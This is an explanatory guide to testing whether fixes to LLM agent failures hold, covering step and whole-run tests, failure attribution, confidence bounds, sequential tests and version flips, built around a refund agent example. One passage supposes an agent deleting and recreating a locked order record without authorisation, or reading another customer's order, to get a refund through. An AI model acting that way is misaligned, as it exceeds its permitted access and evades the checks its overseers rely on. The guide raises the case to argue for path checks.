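Suppose the refund is part of a longer job in which the agent also has to book a courier to collect the kettle and file a claim with the manufacturer. It gets the refund right in 70% of runs and both other tasks right in 60%. If these results are independent, 0.70 × 0.60 = 42% of whole runs succeed. A repair that raises the refund step to 98% brings whole-run success to 0.98 × 0.60, or about 59%. The step improves by 28 percentage points but the whole run by only about 17, because the courier booking and the claim still fail at random.

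A common approximation gives the number of runs, n, that each version needs:

n = 6.18 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates before and after the repair. The factor of 6.18 gives the developer an 80% chance of detecting the improvement and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The whole-run test needs about 107 runs per version, and the step test about 19. The approximation is rough for rates close to 100%, and an exact test of the step would need about two dozen runs. If a whole run takes 20 model calls, the whole-run test takes about 2,140 calls per version, compared with about 19 for a step test that covers one decision.

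The advantage depends on how often the rest of the run succeeds:

| Success rate of the rest of the run | Whole-run success before and after the repair | Whole runs needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% and 98% | 19 |
| 90% | 63% and 88% | 33 |
| 60% | 42% and 59% | 107 |
| 30% | 21% and 29% | 328 |

However, the step test can't detect whether a change harms other steps. If a longer explanation of refunds in the prompt made the agent skip the courier, the refund step would still reach 98%, but more customers would be left with a broken kettle.

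### Prefixes from an older version

A prefix contains the choices of the agent version that produced it. If the repaired agent looks up past refunds before it pays, it never has to choose an amount from the complaint and the order record alone. A step test with the old prefix would then put the agent in a situation it would not reach by itself.

*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measures how quickly a different model departs from a recorded run. It studies routing, where a company switches between cheap and expensive models during a run. Researchers often estimate the effect of a switch from logs, assuming the rest of the run would have gone the same way. Gonuguntla tested this assumption on SWE-bench Verified in about 900 runs, using two small Qwen models with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters. One model worked on a task until it stopped. Gonuguntla then returned to the points 30% and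 70% of the way through, repeated the recorded commands up to each point in a fresh environment, and let either the same model or the other one continue live. The same-model branches show how much runs differ without a switch.

The table gives the average share of the original run's remaining actions that a branch repeated before it first did something different.

| Original model and branch point | Same model continues | Other model continues |
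|---|---|---|
| Small model, 30% | 27.3% | 3.2% |
| Large model, 30% | 73.8% | 8.0% |
| Small model, 70% | 62.7% | 34.4% |
| Large model, 70% | 85.8% | 39.4% |

After an early switch, the new model's first command was different in about three quarters of branches. Five switches changed the result. Three turned a failure into a success, and two turned a success into a failure. None of the 359 same-model branches changed the result. An estimate based on the logs predicted failure for all three new successes and predicted two other successes that did not happen.

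These figures probably overstate the problem for a regression test. Gonuguntla counted commands as the same only if their text matched exactly, so listing the same folder in two ways ended the match. The original runs solved at most 3% of the tasks, so five changed results are weak evidence. A developer who edits a prompt also changes less than one who replaces the model. Gonuguntla checked the rebuilt prefixes by comparing return codes, which show whether a command succeeded, and found a mismatch in only 1 of 708 branches. This check can miss differences, since Liu and Lu found replays whose visible output matched but whose hidden state differed. Even so, branches that switched models differed more than same-model branches in all six sets of runs.

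A late prefix commits the new version to more of the old version's choices, so the better match after late branch points is no reason to prefer late prefixes. Gonuguntla notes that the new model also picks up the style of the messages in the prefix. To check a prefix, a developer can run the new version from the start several times and count how often it reaches the same decision with roughly the same information. If it rarely does, she should take new prefixes from those runs.

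### Good alternatives and later recovery

A step test that accepts only a $39 refund as the next action will fail an agent that first offers a replacement or checks for past refunds. The test should let the agent continue until it sends a refund request or has taken, say, five actions. If the agent hasn't sent a request by then, the developer should count the run as undecided rather than passed, because otherwise an agent that never refunds anybody would pass.

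*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, by engineers at BMW and Amazon Web Services, gives an example of such a test. Scripted replies take a car assistant through a greeting and a diagnosis of the vehicle, and then the real model takes over. The driver needs winter tires, and the test requires the agent to book appointment IX94 with the reason "install winter tires". An exact match makes sense for the appointment number, but for the reason it would wrongly fail an agent that wrote "fit winter tires".

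A step test can also fail an agent that corrects its mistake later. If the refund tool rejected excessive amounts and the agent then sent the correct amount 90% of the time, the step test would still show a 30% failure rate, but only 3% of customers would not get the correct refund.

### Whether to check the path

Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, which would fail agents that take an unexpected but valid route. But a test that checks only the outcome can pass an agent that did something unacceptable to get there. Suppose the refund tool returns an error because the order record is locked. The agent deletes the record, creates an identical one and refunds $39, although nobody authorised it to delete anything. The final database contains one correct refund and an order identical to the original, so the outcome check passes. The check would also miss an agent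 that read another customer's order, since reading a record doesn't change it.

Anthropic's own example of a refund test checks some of the steps the agent takes. It requires the agent to call one tool that verifies the customer's identity and another that sends a confirmation. The company says it included many kinds of checks in the example to show what is available.

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* relies more on the agent's path. The engineers test that an agent for diagnosing cloud outages looks at the system's architecture before the logs. Many services produce similar error messages, so an agent that starts with the logs may suspect the wrong service. That makes the order worth recommending, but it is a weak reason to fail a run that found the right cause another way. The engineers also note that tool checks work in any language. A request for events in Munich should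 lead to the same search whether the user writes in English, German or Chinese.

Path checks are much less brittle if they cover only what the policy forbids or requires. The shop could check that the agent never deletes an order and that it verifies the customer's identity before the first refund. An agent that follows those rules can take any route.

### Finding the step that went wrong

To write a step test, a developer needs to know which decision to test. As Shah points out, the agent usually decides on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one that does the harm. In the kettle incident, the refund tool paid $4,821, but the model had chosen the amount in its previous reply.

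Shah's program looks for the decision by experiment. For each step, it keeps everything before that step, lets the agent decide again, and runs the agent to the end many times. Redoing an early step also redoes all the later ones, so a harmless step can appear to be at fault. In the kettle incident, starting again from the model's first reply would produce the wrong refund about 30% of the time, instead of 100% if every step stayed the same, even though that reply only looked up the order and was fine. Starting from the second reply would also give about 30%. Starting from the third would not help because the money had already gone. Shah therefore chooses the last step at which deciding again still changes the outcome, which here is the second reply.

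Some failures happen only when two steps go wrong, such as when one step enters a wrong amount and a reviewer approves it. Redoing either step could prevent the failure, so testing them one at a time makes each look fully responsible. Shah's program can divide the responsibility between them. In an artificial example with two equally necessary mistakes, it gave them scores of 0.44 and 0.45. The method needs many runs for every step, and Shah has validated it only on artificial cases with known causes.

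### How reliable automatic attribution is

A cheaper method is to give the trace to a model and ask it to name the faulty step, which researchers call failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs in which people had labelled the decisive mistake. According to Shah, the best methods at the time found the exact step in only about 14% of runs.

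Newer methods do better, but still miss the exact step in about half of runs. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods, each with three recent models. The three simple methods from the original work found the exact step in 15% to 38% of runs. DeFA's own method, which maps how each step uses earlier information and traces the effects of suspicious steps, did best. It found the exact step in 49% to 53% of runs and came within three steps in 69% to 72%. Larger models alone may not solve the problem, since *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found that accuracy did not rise consistently with model size.

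Scores are much higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. On 300 of its text runs, Deng and colleagues measured 64% to 72% for the simple methods and 76% to 80% for DeFA. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs on the grounds that attribution on them is "nearly saturated". The higher scores may have a lot to do with how the benchmark's makers produced the failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), they inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This gave them 12,326 failed runs with a known cause, but the errors are artificial.

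Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that inserted errors can be easy to spot for the wrong reasons. They studied 311 Who&When Pro runs by an agent that plays text games. A simple classifier that scored the words of each step separately found the inserted error in every run, while GPT-4.1, which read the whole trace, found 58.8%. The inserted step may state its mistake plainly, or it may carry traces of the insertion, and Xu and Gao could not tell which. The insertion also left the later steps without written reasoning, so choosing the last step with reasoning was right in 310 of the 311 runs. Models they trained on these labels scored almost 100%, then lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when they filled in the missing reasoning. Models without this training lost at most 9 points.

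On another benchmark, AFTraj, a similar classifier found 66% of inserted errors but only 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of inserted errors and 55% of natural ones. The two kinds of failure came mostly from different kinds of tasks, which may explain part of the difference. A developer choosing an attribution tool should still give most weight to its results on natural failures.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 natural failures with complete traces. Among methods that only read the trace, the best found the exact faulty step in 30.3% of cases, even though it was given the correct answer to the task. Without each step's input and the description of the system, its accuracy fell to about 17%. Letting it rerun the agent from suspected steps raised accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. Keeping a full record of what the model received therefore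 helped more than the reruns did.

Accuracy is also low because there may be no single right answer. When Chen and colleagues' annotators first labelled the steps independently, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.64 out of 1. Under the study's definition, if another part of the system had the job of catching a mistake and missed it, the decisive step is the miss, such as a reviewer's approval of a wrong refund. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 Who&When cases and considered 14 of the labels uncertain, often because the agent had tried several plans that each went wrong separately. GPT-5 matched 53% of the clear labels and 7% of the uncertain ones.

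Ma and colleagues therefore test a suspected cause by changing the agent's plan or instructions at that point and running it from there three times. Between 18% and 49% of these attempts succeeded, depending on the tasks. For three of the four task sets, they also report that they confirmed 15% to 35% of the suspected causes, refuted 14% to 24%, and got no clear result for 29% to 67%, with the rest partly confirmed. In one unclear case, the new instruction was to jump to the end of a web page, but the agent had no tool for that. After the researchers added one and improved the handling of PDF files, the method solved three cases that had been unclear.

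They count a cause as confirmed if at least two of the three runs succeed. This standard is too weak for a failure like the shop's. If the agent already chooses the right amount 70% of the time, a change that does nothing would still meet it 78% of the time. A developer should also restart the agent from the same point without any change and compare the two success rates.

### Choosing a test for the refund

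Every incident worth keeping should have a whole-run test, since only that measures what the customer gets. A step test is worth adding if the rest of the run often fails or is expensive, and if reruns have confirmed which decision goes wrong. Either test should also include any path rules in the policy.

For the kettle complaint, the shop should rely on the whole-run test. The agent made the same mistake in all 6 failed runs and succeeded in the other 14, so the rest of the run seems to work nearly every time. The whole-run test therefore needs about as many runs as a step test, and each run takes only a few model calls. The developers should add rules against deleting orders and reading other customers' records.

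They might still use a step test to compare several wordings of a prompt quickly, then confirm the best one with whole runs. If the agent later has to arrange the courier and the manufacturer's claim as well, the step test would be the better way to measure the refund repair, because it needs 19 runs per version instead of 107. They would still need some whole runs to check whether the new prompt had disrupted the other two jobs.

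## Deciding that a failure is fixed

The shop's developers rewrite the part of the prompt that explains the order record and run the refund test once. It passes, but the old agent also passes 70% of the time, so they need a definition of "fixed" that they can check with a limited number of runs. They could call the failure fixed when its rate is below a level the shop can tolerate, or when the rate has fallen by a stated amount. Requiring a rate of zero doesn't work, because no number of runs without a failure can rule out a very small rate.

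The tolerable failure rate depends on how often the situation comes up and how much harm each failure does. If the agent overpays a refund by about $4,000 five times a month, and does so in 30% of complaints of this kind, the shop must get about 200 of these complaints a year. A 5% failure rate would still mean 10 wrong refunds a year, costing about $40,000. A 1% rate would mean two, costing about $8,000.

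The rate should include every way of failing the test, such as refusing a valid claim, and not just the original mistake.

### What a series of clean runs shows

Suppose the developers run the new version nine times and see no failures. If the failure rate were still 30%, the chance of this would be 0.7⁹, or about 4%. That is fairly good evidence that the rate has fallen, but it gives little indication of how far. An agent that fails 25% of the time would pass all nine runs about 7.5% of the time.

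To find out how high the rate could still be, the developers can calculate an upper confidence bound. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proves the validity of the standard version, the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is the highest failure rate at which a result as good as the observed one would still have at least a chosen probability, usually 5%. An agent with failure rate p has n clean runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the bound after n clean runs:

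upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 20 runs, 3 ÷ n is a good approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Clean runs, with no failures | Chance of this if the rate is still 30% | 95% upper bound on the new rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4% | 28% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 14% |
| 59 | Less than one in a billion | 5% |
| 299 | Practically zero | 1% |

Twenty clean runs are overwhelming evidence against a 30% failure rate, but the agent might still fail one time in eight. To rule out a 5% failure rate, the shop needs 59 clean runs.

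Many programs estimate the uncertainty of a pass rate by putting the observed rate p into the standard error formula, √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). With no failures, this gives zero, which misleadingly implies that the developers know the rate exactly. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) warn in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that such a result does not establish a true rate of zero or one.

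Requiring 59 clean runs also rejects many good repairs. A version that fails 1% of the time, well below the limit, has only a 55% chance of passing. The developers could instead plan 93 runs and allow one failure, which also rules out a 5% failure rate. The same version would then pass 76% of the time. They have to choose the plan before they start, because adding runs after a failure until the numbers look acceptable raises the chance of accepting a bad repair above 5%.

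### Comparing two measured versions

The calculation for nine clean runs assumed that the old failure rate was exactly 30%, but the developers estimated that rate from only 20 runs. Six failures in 20 runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 54%. If the true rate were 12%, the agent would pass nine runs in a row 32% of the time without any repair.

Fisher's exact test takes the uncertainty about both versions into account. Suppose the new version has no failures in 20 runs. Together, the two versions have 40 runs and 6 failures. If the repair did nothing, the failures could have fallen on any 6 of the 40 runs. The chance that all 6 would fall among the old version's 20 is

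(20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 × 15) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36 × 35) ≈ 0.010

This is the one-sided p-value, the chance of a result at least this favourable to the new version if the failure rate had not changed. A conventional limit is 0.05. With half as many runs and the same rates, 3 failures in 10 against 0 in 10, the p-value is 0.105, so the developers couldn't rule out luck at that limit. If they keep the original 20 runs of the old version, they need 12 runs of the new one without a failure to get below 0.05, compared with 9 if they knew the old version's failure rate exactly.

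One failure in the new version's 20 runs would raise the p-value from 0.010 to 0.046, and two would raise it to 0.118. When failures are rare, extra runs without failures in both versions add little evidence of a difference. *PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to a user's state, found 6 safety failures in 72 cases with one set-up and 1 in 72 with another. Its two-sided p-value, which counts differences in either direction, was 0.116. The one-sided value is half that, 0.058, which is slightly weaker evidence than the 0.046 for 6 failures against 1 with 20 runs each. *PresenceBench* treats the difference as a hypothesis to investigate, not an established effect.

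A low p-value is evidence that the failure rate fell, but it doesn't measure the size of the drop. If failures fall from 6 of 20 to 0 of 20, a 95% interval for the improvement runs from about 8 to 52 percentage points (using the Newcombe–Wilson method, as *PresenceBench* does). If the shop had defined "fixed" as a drop of at least 20 points, this result would not be enough, because the interval includes smaller drops.

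Many of the changes Milletarì and Kundu observed may be noise. They ran a Qwen model repeatedly on each of 507 business tasks, before and after further training. The observed pass rate changed on 417 tasks, but the 95% interval for the change excluded zero on only 164. Even 164 may be too high, because their standard-error formula gives zero for a version with no failures. That method would count 4 failures in 20 runs against none in 20 as a real change, although Fisher's test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.11.

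### Stopping as soon as the evidence is good enough

The first few runs are often enough to show that a repair is very good or very bad, which makes the remaining runs unnecessary. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets developers check the results after every run and stop when the evidence is strong enough. They have to choose two failure rates in advance, one that would mean the repair did nothing and one that would mean it worked. For the refund, these could be 30% and 5%.

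After each run, the developers calculate how many times more likely the results so far are at a 5% failure rate than at a 30% failure rate. The ratio starts at 1. A clean run has probability 0.95 at the lower rate and 0.70 at the higher one, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.95 ÷ 0.70 = 1.357. A failure multiplies it by 0.05 ÷ 0.30, or one sixth.

If the developers accept a 5% chance of error in each direction, they stop and accept the fix when the ratio reaches 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19, or reject it when the ratio falls to 1 ÷ 19. Any sequence of results that reaches 19 is at least 19 times as likely at a 5% failure rate as at a 30% failure rate, so an unrepaired agent can reach 19 at most about 5% of the time.

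- After 9 clean runs the ratio is 15.6, and after 10 it is 21.2, so 10 clean runs are enough to accept the fix.
- If one of the early runs fails, the developers need 16 clean runs in total, because 1.357¹⁶ ÷ 6 = 22.
- Two failures in the first four runs are enough to reject it.

If the new rate really is 5%, the test takes about 14 runs on average. A plan with a fixed number of runs and the same limits on error would take 24, and would accept up to three failures.

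Wald's sequential test needs only 10 clean runs here, while ruling out a 5% failure rate takes 59. It needs fewer because it only chooses between two named rates, and 10 clean runs are much more likely at 5% than at 30%. The upper bound on the failure rate after those 10 runs is still 26%. If the repair had cut the rate to 15%, the test would accept it about half the time. The test is therefore good for quickly discarding repairs that don't work, but the shop should not use it alone to certify a rate of 5%.

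Checking after every run whether to stop testing is safe only with a method designed for it. Suppose a developer has read that nine clean runs are good evidence of a fix, and she keeps running an unrepaired agent until she sees nine in a row. If the agent fails 30% of the time, she has about a 28% chance of seeing that streak within 30 runs, compared with 4% if she does only nine runs.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes Bayesian stopping rules instead. A Bayesian analysis starts with a distribution of plausible failure rates and updates it after each run, and its conclusion does not depend on why the developer stopped. If she starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, 20 clean runs give a 66% probability that the rate is below 5%, and she needs 58 clean runs to reach 95%. Since 58 is almost the same number as before, the Bayesian method saves runs only if she has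 good reason to start with a more optimistic distribution. The paper also cautions that the stopping decision may be invalid if the model changes during the test or if earlier results influence which items come next.

### Counting the wrong runs

The old rate should not include the run that revealed the failure. The developers are testing this request because that run failed, so including it would bias the rate. The shop's 6 of 20 therefore excludes the kettle incident.

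The mistake matters most for rare failures. Suppose a failure happens once in 1,000 runs, and a developer repeats the customer's request four times without seeing it again. If she counts the original incident as a fifth run, she estimates a failure rate of 20%. She then changes the prompt and gets 14 runs without a failure. At a 20% failure rate, the chance of that would be 4%, so she concludes that the change worked. At the true rate, the chance was 98.6% even if she had changed nothing.

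Trying many repairs creates a similar illusion. If the developers write ten prompts that do nothing and run each one nine times, there is about a 34% chance that at least one has no failures:

1 − (1 − 0.7⁹)¹⁰ ≈ 0.34

Developers should choose the most promising prompt, then test it again and count only the new runs. If they require nine new runs without a failure, the chance of accepting a useless prompt falls to between 1% and 2%. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) uses this two-stage approach to study repairs to failed agent runs. In one experiment with agents in a grid world, it tried each possible repair five times, chose three candidates for each failed run, and tried those another 24 times. Only 62% of the failed runs had a candidate that seemed to raise the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points.

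### Repeated attempts and repeated success

Researchers often summarise repeated runs with two measures whose names are easy to confuse. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds with probability s in each independent run, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k and pass^k = s^k

The shop's unrepaired agent has a pass@3 of 97% and a pass^3 of 34%. Pass@k is a poor measure of a repair to a refund agent, because the customer gets the result of one attempt, and even the unrepaired agent nearly always succeeds at least once in three. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep one that works.

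Studies of automatic repair have the same problem. In full reruns, Luan and colleagues counted a failure as repaired if one of up to three attempts succeeded. By that standard, the shop's failure would count as repaired 97% of the time even without a repair. Such studies therefore need a control that gets the same number of attempts without the repair.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) returned failing agents to an earlier point and let them continue either with a repair or, as a control, with only a fresh attempt. The fresh attempt alone rescued 16% of runs, so only success beyond that counted in a repair's favour. One repair targeted the most common kind of mistake by sending arithmetic to a calculator that the agent already had, but it was not clearly better than a fresh attempt (p = 0.17).

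Pass^k comes from the benchmark τ-bench, and Anthropic recommends it for agents that customers expect to work every time. It is hard to estimate from a few runs. *AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a system for testing agents, gives an example in which an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs and its pass^8 is reported as 2.2%, but raising the 80% success rate to the eighth power gives about 17%.

The lower figure comes from the standard estimator, which takes all possible groups of 8 from the 10 runs and calculates the share in which every run succeeded. Only one of the 45 groups leaves out both failures. Milletarì and Kundu explain that this estimator is right on average, while raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates on average. But the standard estimator can still be far off in any single experiment. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, it gives 100% in about 11% of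 ten-run experiments, 20% in 27%, 2.2% in 30%, and zero in the rest. These average to the correct value of 17%, but no single experiment gives that answer. *AgentWorld* should therefore not have presented 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row would have a good experience. For a single repair, the failure rate and its upper bound are easier to interpret.

The shop shouldn't use outcome consistency to judge a repair. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines it as whether an agent consistently succeeds or consistently fails at the same task, so an agent whose failure rate rose from 30% to 100% would become more consistent.

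### Runs that are not independent

All these formulas assume that the runs are independent and that the failure rate stays the same. Suppose the lookup tool chooses an arrangement of fields only when the test copy of the shop starts. In 30% of copies the order number comes first, and the agent then always refunds the wrong amount. If the developers run the test 20 times in one copy, they have a 70% chance of seeing no failures, because all 20 runs have the same arrangement. With a new copy for each run, the chance is 0.08%. The same problem can occur if the model provider returns one stored answer to several identical requests.

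Using the same request every time also limits what the developers can conclude. After 59 clean runs on order 4821, they have good evidence about that order, but perhaps not about an order for three items with a discount. To show that the agent handles broken goods in general, they need to test it on varied orders.

Milletarì and Kundu give a formula for the uncertainty in this situation. With M tasks and N runs of each, the variance of the average pass rate is

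(variance between tasks + average variance within a task ÷ N) ÷ M

Running the same tasks more times reduces only the second part. In the paper's simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 different tasks gave 2.5 points, which is too small by a factor of 2.9. So if the tasks differ a lot, developers learn more about the agent's general ability by spreading a fixed number of runs over more tasks.

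They can also compare the old and new versions on each order separately. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) counts a task as consistently solved if every run succeeds, then uses McNemar's test to compare how many tasks gained and lost that status. If seven orders gained it and one lost it, the one-sided p-value would be 0.035. However, whether an order counts as consistently solved depends on the number of runs. An agent that fails an order 5% of the time would still pass all five of five runs 77% of the time.

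### Stricter standards for severe failures

A 5% limit on the failure rate might be reasonable when the failure is getting a customer's name wrong, but not when it is deleting the customer's account. For more serious failures, the shop can lower the limit, require more confidence, or do both. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 clean runs at 95% confidence and 459 at 99%.

Using repeated runs to confirm a fix is impractical for very rare failures. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) considers models that produce unsafe output about once in a million attempts, and notes that a normal testing budget, such as ten attempts per prompt, will probably never reveal that output. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would take about 3 million clean runs.

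It is usually better to block the severe outcome with a rule outside the model, for example by having the refund tool reject any amount above the order's price. The developers can then tolerate a higher failure rate from the model, but they still need to check that the rule covers every way a payment can be made.

### Software that automates the decision

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents an open-source tool that applies many of these methods. Bhardwaj, the paper's only author, is an independent researcher, and the results are self-reported. The tool calculates a 95% interval for a version's pass rate. It passes the version if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, fails it if the whole interval is below, and otherwise calls the result inconclusive. In one example, the required rate is 85% and the agent passes 90% of its runs. The result is inconclusive after 50 and 100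 runs, but a pass after 200.

The third verdict is a good idea because developers otherwise tend to treat "we found no significant difference" as "there is no difference". By this standard, the shop would need 73 clean runs to show a pass rate of at least 95%. This is more than the earlier 59 mainly because the tool's interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side instead of 5% on one.

Some of the paper's other numbers are less reliable. It says that detecting a drop of ten percentage points takes about 100 runs, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of catching a real drop. That is right for a drop from 90% to 80% if the developers already know the old rate is 90%. If they have to measure both versions, the paper's formula gives 215 runs for each. With 100 runs each, they would catch the drop only about 64% of the time.

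The tool reports a regression only if the p-value is low enough and the observed drop is at least as large as the smallest drop the developers care about. If they set this minimum to ten points and the true drop is exactly ten, the tool will miss the regression about half the time, however many runs they do, because the observed drop will be smaller than ten. They should set the minimum well below the drop they want to catch.

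Bhardwaj tested the tool with five models on shopping, customer support and coding tasks, in 7,605 runs that cost $227 in total. The headline result is that Wald's sequential test needed 78% fewer runs than a fixed plan of 100. But every agent passed every run in this comparison, so the test always stopped after the same number of runs, 22, and the saving follows from the settings. For an agent that passes either 90% or 80% of the time, the paper's formulas give an average of about 54 runs, a saving of roughly half. (The paper states 52 and 34.)

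The tool also computes a "behavioural fingerprint" of each run, a list of 14 numbers describing features such as which tools the agent used, how many steps it took and what it cost. A statistical test then compares the fingerprints of two versions. Bhardwaj reports that this detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time (79% or 80% elsewhere in the text), while pass/fail results detected none. Since the pass rate never fell and Bhardwaj had not yet run the experiments with deliberately introduced regressions, these figures do not show that fingerprints can find failures. A changed fingerprint may be a reason to read some traces, but it cannot show whether a repair worked, because a successful repair should change the agent's behaviour too.

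The paper claims a 100% cost saving from analysing stored traces instead of running the agent. This can work for some checks on an existing version, but as Bhardwaj acknowledges, testing a new version for regressions requires new runs. The shop can reuse its 20 runs of the old agent if the model and the test environment have not changed, but it has to pay for runs of the repaired one.

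## Tracking fixes across model and scaffold versions

The shop can compare a new version of its agent with saved results only if it recorded which model, prompt and test database produced them. Without that record, a result such as "20 of 20 passed" is of little use six months later.

### What to store with each result

A change to an agent's model, sampling settings, prompt, tools or the rest of its scaffold makes a new version. The result of a test also depends on the environment and the check, so the shop's record for the refund test might look like this (all entries are invented):

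| What to store | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Model | The provider's dated model name, temperature 1, medium reasoning effort |
| Prompt | The full text of prompt 31 |
| Tool definitions | Names, descriptions and arguments of both tools, as the model receives them |
| Scaffold | Commit 7f3a2c (a commit is a saved version of the code with its own identifier) |
| Environment | Database snapshot 12, simulated payment service 4, empty agent memory |
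| Check | Refund check 3 |
| Runs | 20 runs on 14 May, 20 passes |

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a longer "harness card" that adds limits on steps and time, rules for retries and for shortening the context, and the actions that need a person's approval.

Teams can easily forget to track the version of the check along with the versions of the model and scaffold. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) scored the same replies to an instruction-following benchmark with a strict check and with one that forgave small formatting differences. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on the strict check, but only 0.04 points lower on the lenient one. A team that switched checks between the two models could see a false regression or miss a real one.

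If the agent has a memory, the new version may inherit notes and habits from the old one. In *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), a small Qwen model took over shopping sessions from a larger one and scored about 35 points higher than when it handled every session itself. The shop should therefore test a new model with the memory it will inherit. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) recommends recording which model and prompt built the memory, so that regressions are easier to explain.

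Even a dated model name may not guarantee the same behaviour. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) repeated an experiment a month later with the same dated version of GPT-4o, and a strong effect found in May was absent from all eight runs in June. The paper attributes the change to an unannounced update, but this is one case and an outsider can't confirm the cause.

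### Fix rates and reopened failures

The fix rate is the share of known failures that meet a stated criterion for being fixed in a given version. The reopening rate is the share of previously fixed failures that no longer meet it. Suppose the shop has 40 known failures and version 12 fixes 30 of them, a fix rate of 75%. Version 13 fixes 4 more, but 3 of the 30 return. The fix rate rises to 31 of 40, or 77.5%, while the reopening rate is 3 of 30, or 10%.

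The fix rate also falls when the developers add new incidents that a version doesn't fix. Adding 20 of these would lower version 13's rate from 77.5% to 52% even though the agent hasn't changed, so the developers should compare versions on the same list of failures.

One failed run is not enough to reopen a repaired failure. If each of the 30 repaired failures still occurs in 2% of runs, running every test once gives a 45% chance of seeing at least one failure. Developers should run the failed test more times and apply the same criterion they used to accept the repair.

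Few people have published reopening rates for agents. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, kept a ledger of 118 failures by the coding agents that maintain his personal records. After a fix, 39 recurred, 8 did not, and the outcome of the other 71 is unknown, so the true rate could be anywhere from 33% to 93%. Of the fixes, 57 corrected only the affected file. He also counted any later failure of the same kind, such as another outdated document, as a recurrence, which is a much broader definition than a return of the shop's refund mistake.

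### Flips between two versions

A flip is a test whose result changes between two versions. Suppose the shop now has 200 tests and runs each once on both versions:

| | Passes in the new version | Fails in the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in the old version | 172 | 8 |
| Failed in the old version | 12 | 8 |

The number of passing tests rises from 180 to 184, but 8 tests that used to pass now fail. If all 8 involve refunds, the shop may not want this release.

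*AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) proposes deciding on releases mainly by flips, which are tests whose results change between versions. The regression rate is the share of previously passing tests that now fail. If 8 of 180 now fail, the rate is 4.4%. The fix rate is the share of previously failing tests that now pass, so 12 of 20 gives 60%. Some studies divide by all the tests instead, which would make the regression rate 8 ÷ 200 = 4%.

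McNemar's exact test checks whether the net gain could be luck. It leaves out the 180 tests whose results didn't change. If the two versions were equally good overall, each of the 20 flips would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 would occur about half the time (p ≈ 0.50). The extra four passes are therefore no evidence of improvement. But the test measures only the balance of flips, so 40 real regressions and 40 real fixes would give a p-value of 1 even though many customers would be worse off.

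Some or all of the 8 regressions may be luck too. Suppose each of 200 tests passes 95% of the time, and the developers compare two identical versions with one run each. The expected number that pass first and then fail is

200 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5

They should also expect 9.5 apparent fixes. *AgentDevel* runs each test once, so with tests like these it would report a regression rate of about 5% for an unchanged version.

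Rerunning the apparent regressions on the new version removes most false alarms, since only about 0.5 of the 9.5 would fail again. However, it also removes many real regressions. A test whose pass rate has dropped from 95% to 70% has only a 29% chance of showing up as a regression in the first place, and if it does, it will usually pass the second run. For important tests, developers need repeated runs on both versions, whether or not they see a flip.

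Xu and Wu measured how many regressions go unnoticed when each question is run only once per model version. They ran 900 benchmark questions 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted a question as a reliable regression if its pass rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. They found 202 reliable regressions across all their comparisons. When they picked one run at random from each version, only 87 of the 202 appeared as pass-to-fail flips. The single runs showed 175 such flips in total, so about half were reliable regressions. Another 8 were on questions where the newer model had reliably improved.

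### What model updates break

Researchers studied this problem in classifiers before they studied it in agents. They use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) credits the definition to Xie and colleagues in 2021. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), Xie and colleagues also tried to prevent negative flips by training the new model with a limit on their number.

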